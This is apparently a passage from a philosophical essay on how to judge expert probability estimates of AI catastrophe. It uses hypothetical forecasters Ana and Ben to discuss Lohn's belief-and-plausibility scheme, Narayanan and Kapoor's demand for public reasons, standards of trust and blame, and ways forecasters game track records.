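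For a catastrophe, Lohn divides a total of 1 between certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is

*C* / (*C* + *N*)

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge, as this table with invented divisions for Ana and Ben shows:

| | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
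|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, claiming no ignorance | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Ana, admitting much ignorance | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.8 | 0.801 | 0.5% |
| Ben, claiming no ignorance | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Ben, admitting much ignorance | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 15% |

If both admit much ignorance, they almost agree about how plausible a catastrophe is, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 30. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. These are good questions for either of them, and Ana would probably struggle to answer them after one afternoon.

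The extra numbers don't solve the problem of trust. Lohn accepts that they are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and his methods of combining them can give very different results. Suppose two experts with independent evidence have *C* values of 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule.

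Lohn also lets an analyst discount an expert's testimony. If she considers him only 30% reliable, she multiplies his *C* and *N* by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. But to do this for Ben, she would already have to know roughly how reliable he is.

### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of AI extinction, but not to people making them as an academic exercise or to companies using them. They point out that someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone a reason, because people are free to ignore the odds. But when a government restricts what people may do, it has to explain why, and if it relied on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable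 people can reject.

This is a standard for using power, and an estimate can fail it and still be accurate. If Ben had an excellent sense of danger but couldn't explain it, a friend might be wise to listen to him, but a government couldn't ban the open release of AI models on that basis. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The first collider review gave its reasons in public and still contained a mistake about its bounds, though Kent could find the mistake because the reasons were public.

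Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. They also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. The reader also asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. These are fair objections. A government that lets a company release a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they can reasonably ask for an explanation too.

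Another commenter pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from either Ana's estimate of 0.5% or Ben's of 15%. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and a policy would reduce its probability by a tenth. The policy would save four million lives on average if Ana is right and 120 million if Ben is right, and either number would justify spending a great deal of money. But if the policy increased the probability by a tenth, it would cause the same numbers of deaths on average. The government may therefore need to know whether the policy would raise or lower the risk more than it needs to know whose estimate is right.

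Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of calculations like this because, when billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up probability can make drastic measures seem necessary. That is a good reason to ask where the probability came from, but a smaller one may be no better supported.

### Four purposes

The right standard depends on what someone wants to decide.

| Purpose | Standard it favours | What people can still dispute |
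|---|---|---|
| Whether a belief is justified | Reliability, for reliabilists; the believer's evidence or conduct, for many of their opponents | Which theory of justification is correct |
| Whom to praise or blame | Responsibility | How much inquiry the person's role required |
| Whom to trust | Reliability, with conduct as indirect evidence | How far skill and care carry over to a new kind of event |
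| What a government may act on | Reasons that the public can examine | Who has to provide them, and how good they must be |

Philosophers haven't settled the question in the first row, and Goldman's distinction between strong and weak justification shows that even a reliabilist can recognize blamelessness. A critic who has to make a decision about Ana or Ben can usually use one of the other rows.

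Ben deserves praise for his five years of work if he gave both sides a fair hearing. Ana has done nothing wrong if she mentions her 0.5% estimate to friends and tells them how little she has read. She would deserve blame if she gave a minister the same figure and let him assume that she had studied the subject. These judgments would be the same if Ben and Ana had each reached the other's estimate.

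On trust, neither of them should expect others to adopt a figure on their word alone. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 5% without hearing from either of them. He gives Ana's figure a weight of 0.3 because of her record, Ben's a weight of 0.1 because of his care, and his own the remaining 0.6. His new estimate is

0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 4.65%

If Ana had said 15% and Ben 0.5%, the same weights would give 7.55%. A reader who accepts 4.65% but would have changed the weights rather than accept 7.55% is choosing whom to trust by their estimates. Another reader might reasonably give Ben more weight than Ana, but would also have to keep those weights if the two had given different estimates.

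The swap does change what a government may act on. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the burden falls on whoever's figure supports restrictions, which is Ben before the swap and Ana after it. This is acceptable because the rule concerns what the government would do to people, not who is the better judge. The rule doesn't imply that the person without the burden is more likely to be right. Ben could meet part of the burden by publishing each step of his argument. If Ana had said 15%, she would have little to publish after one afternoon, however good her record.

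### How people can game each standard

People who know how they will be judged can try to look good by that standard without deserving to. Track records are easy to make misleading by selecting which results to report. If 1,000 people each guess whether ten events will happen, and each event is as likely to happen as not, about one person will get all ten right. If the public hears only from that person, she will seem skilled. A single forecaster can produce the same effect by making hundreds of predictions and publicising the best ten. Critics can guard against this by insisting on a dated list of all a forecaster's predictions, on questions that someone else chose.

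Displays of rigour are harder to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and suggest that people find numerical risk estimates more convincing because most numbers come from some proper method. They cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, but a forecaster who had worked out nothing could give the same number.

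Ben could make his estimate look more rigorous by multiplying six probabilities of 73% and reporting 15.13%. But if each probability could reasonably be anywhere from 60% to 85%, the product could be from about 5% to 38%, so the decimal places add no information about the risk. He should report the range, and so should anyone who reaches 0.5% by a similar calculation.

Precise numbers may not convey much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for them to call anyone a techno-optimist. People could also give a high figure to show commitment to AI safety, or a low one to seem hard-headed to fellow sceptics, so critics should be equally suspicious of both.

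People can fake careful conduct too, for example by replying at length to weak objections or by listing papers they have barely read. But faking does less harm when the only way to pass a check is to do the work. Battaly describes a student who considers alternative ideas in her essays only to get good grades. If her professor rewards the search for truth, she will still consider them properly. Critics can test Ben the same way by letting his opponents choose which steps he must defend. If he prepares thoroughly only to protect his reputation, he may deserve less praise, but his argument will have been scrutinized just as closely.

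Both sides of a dispute can also abuse a demand for public reasons. Opponents of a restriction can reject every explanation as too speculative, and its supporters can publish hundreds of pages that no outsider has time to check. A government could make both tactics harder by appointing critics from each side and announcing, before it sees any estimate, what evidence would be enough for it to act.
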